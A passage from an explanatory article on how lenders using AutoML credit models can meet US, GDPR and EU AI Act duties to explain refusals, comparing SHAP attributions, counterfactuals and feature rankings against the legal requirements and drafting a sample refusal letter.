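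On a scorecard, each shortfall equals the factor's Shapley value, measured against that group, with the sign reversed, so SHAP does exactly what the commentary describes. A tree ensemble doesn't assign points to each factor, so neither of the two methods applies to it directly. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results, but a lender that can't calculate either method's results has nothing to compare its SHAP values with. It is reasonable to treat Shapley values as the natural extension of the two methods, but the commentary doesn't confirm this.

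The choice of comparison group can remove a reason from the notice. Ben's late payment had a share of 0.30 when he was compared with applicants who had neither of his problems, but zero when he was compared with applicants who also had a late payment and still qualified. The commentary does not settle whether the late payment is a principal reason that the lender has to disclose.

Applicants who only just passed are usually the better comparison group, because a refused applicant wants to know what separated her from a loan. The lender should choose a group before it looks at individual results. Otherwise it could pick, for each applicant, the group that gives the least awkward reasons.

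### What remains of the CFPB's two circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender has the same duty to give reasons whatever technology it uses, including complex models, and that it may not use an algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence.

In a footnote especially relevant to AutoML, the circular warned that explanation methods applied after training only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This warning fits surrogates well, but it fits exact Shapley values for the deployed model less well because they don't approximate its scores, although they still depend on the baseline.

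Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), a lender could not rely on the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample notices if those reasons did not specifically and accurately describe the lender's actual reasons. The circular also ruled out overly broad reasons, according to *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023), a summary by the law firm Cooley. The American Bankers Association objected that the CFPB had issued the circular without consulting the industry.

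The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave general reasons, mainly that it now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It did not dispute the content of either circular on complex models, and it left open whether it would reissue some guidance. It also said it was cutting back its enforcement.

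The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the withdrawal of the circulars left the statute, the regulation and the official commentary unchanged. A lender must therefore still give specific and accurate reasons, and a court could still find the circulars' reasoning persuasive.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column for the mortgage trade, describes a Circular 2026-03 from May 2026. The description resembles the 2022 circular so closely that the number may be a mistake, and a lender should find the document itself before relying on it.

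A larger change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes affects adverse action notices. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations challenged the rule in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October.

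Another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), has issued AI guidance for national banks. The campaign group Better Markets says this guidance ignores the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026).

A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require more. Banks will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A ranking, attribution or counterfactual cannot replace the data itself. The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026), so some borrowers will be protected after they get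 a loan.

### Automated decisions under European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

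Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person see the personal data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing for them. The European Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 in November 2025, so lenders should check the version in force.

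These rights would offer little protection if companies could avoid them by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency told the applicant her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

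In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise a loan applicant could be left without an explanation, because the credit agency would not owe her one and the bank might not know how the score was calculated.

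In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but the Court of Justice set no percentage. If a loan officer follows the model in 92 of 100 cases, the lender appears to draw strongly on the score, but it could argue that the other eight show real judgement. The judgment also concerned an outside agency, not a lender that scores applicants with its own AutoML model and has its own staff approve the results. EU data protection authorities advise that a decision still falls under Article 22 if the human check is only a token one, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

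### What Dun & Bradstreet Austria had to explain

In Case C-203/22, the Court went on to consider what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good, so knowing it did not help her understand the refusal.

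The judgment of 27 February 2025 entitles a person like CK to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. It must also enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

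The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. It rejected both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step as sufficient explanations, because most people could not understand either.

This suggestion supports giving the applicant a counterfactual, or a small table of them, rather than a list of attributions. Such a table could show the applicant's scores with zero to three late payments. However, the Court left the decision in CK's case to the Austrian court and did not rule that one counterfactual is always enough.

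The words "actually applied" also matter for AutoML. If a lender uses an ensemble to refuse an applicant and the software explains only its best single model, the explanation describes a procedure that the lender did not apply to her. A surrogate has the same weakness, even when its score is close to that of the model it approximates. The judgment sets no minimum standard for how closely a surrogate must match that model.

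Companies often respond to such requests by citing trade secrets, but the Court did not let them decide for themselves whether to withhold the information. As MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) summarises, a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law also cannot rule out access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did.

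A company can usually explain a decision without disclosing its algorithm. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* distinguishes between the two in its account of the judgment. For example, a lender can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, without revealing its ensemble's weights. But a lender whose software uses a proprietary explanation method may be unable to show a court how the vendor calculated the reasons.

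### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when a decision is automated and a person has little part in it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say.

A person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, not the company that sold it. It must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

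The right covers the systems in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, decide who receives public benefits, select job applicants or set prices for health and life insurance. Most medical software is high-risk under a different part of the Act because it counts as a medical device. A patient flagged by a hospital's model may therefore have no right under Article 86 unless the system also appears in Annex III, as emergency triage systems do.

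Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. This may be the case for consumer loans, because a 2023 directive on consumer credit lets borrowers request a clear explanation and human review of any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing. Member states were due to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, to 2 December 2027.

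On one reading, Article 86 already applies. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* states that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* adds that the general application date is unchanged and that the amendment postpones application only for particular duties and types of system.

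On the other reading, nobody can use the right until December 2027, because it exists only for high-risk systems and the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is in Chapter III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new date as applying to the systems themselves, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, states that the rules for Annex III systems apply from that date.

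The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. A lender that receives a request now would be wise to answer it, because the GDPR or the credit directive may require much of the same information anyway.

### Which explanations would be enough

The table compares three kinds of AutoML explanation with each legal duty. The Court of Justice has commented on only one of these combinations, counterfactuals under the GDPR. The other entries are interpretations of the legal texts.

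| Duty | Global ranking | Attributions | Counterfactual | What the lender must add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECOA and Regulation B | No | Yes, if they accurately describe the deployed model | Not if it leaves out a principal reason | A timely notice in plain words |
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | No | Probably not alone | Possibly, for how the data affected the result | The data, the consequences, human review and a way to contest |
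| AI Act Article 86 | No | For the main elements only | For the main elements only | What the model and the staff each did |

A global feature ranking does not meet any of these legal requirements because it is the same for every applicant. A notice based on it would wrongly give debt as the reason for Ana's refusal, and she might waste time disputing it.

In the United States, a counterfactual can fail to meet the legal requirement. The most useful one for Carla would mention only her card debt, but a lender that left out her past bankruptcy would probably be omitting a principal reason for its decision. In Europe, the same counterfactual would be closer to what the Court suggested.

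Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires the lender to explain to the applicant what role the system played in the decision, and no output from the model can do this. SHAP values are the same whether an officer spent an hour on the file or approved the refusal without opening it. The lender therefore needs a record of who saw the score, what else they considered and whether they could have decided differently.

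### Whether attributions are reasons

There is a good case that attributions are adequate reasons, at least in the United States. The commentary's methods compare each factor with a group's average, as an attribution does on a scorecard. The law requires a lender to disclose which factors counted but not to justify why they should count, and exact attributions for the deployed model can identify those factors. They can also serve the purposes that the 2022 circular attributed to the notice. An applicant who learns that late payments counted against her can check whether the record is right, and a lender that has to name a factor may reconsider using it.

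The objection to giving attributions as reasons is that they only look like reasons. A human officer who cites late payments implies that they make default more likely. A model can use a feature that doesn't, such as payday in the example with bank balances. Citing "timing of application" would describe that model correctly but mislead the applicant about her own risk. She would also find it difficult to contest, because the lender has claimed only that the model used the timing, not that the timing matters.

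Attributions also give the lender too much freedom, because it can choose the comparison group, how to fill in absent features and often the model. Different combinations of these choices may produce different but defensible lists of reasons. If the lender can pick from these lists after refusing an application, the list it sends is weak evidence of why it refused.

The objections are strongest where the applicant has to be able to contest the decision, as in the EU. The US notice asks for less, and attributions are a reasonable way to prepare it if the lender fixes its method in advance and checks it against the deployed pipeline. Even there, a few direct tests would make the letter more useful. For the applicant who scored 0.28, a letter that aimed to meet both American and European requirements might read:

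> Our model estimated your risk of default at 28%, and we refuse applications above 25%. A loan officer checked your documents and agreed with the refusal. The main reasons were your three late payments in the last two years and the short history of your oldest account. With two late payments and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 24%. The next page lists all the data we used. If any of it is wrong, or you disagree with the decision, you can ask for a review by someone with the authority to change it.

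An AutoML tool can supply the two estimates and help identify the main reasons, but the lender has to supply everything else. The sentence about the loan officer also has to be true.
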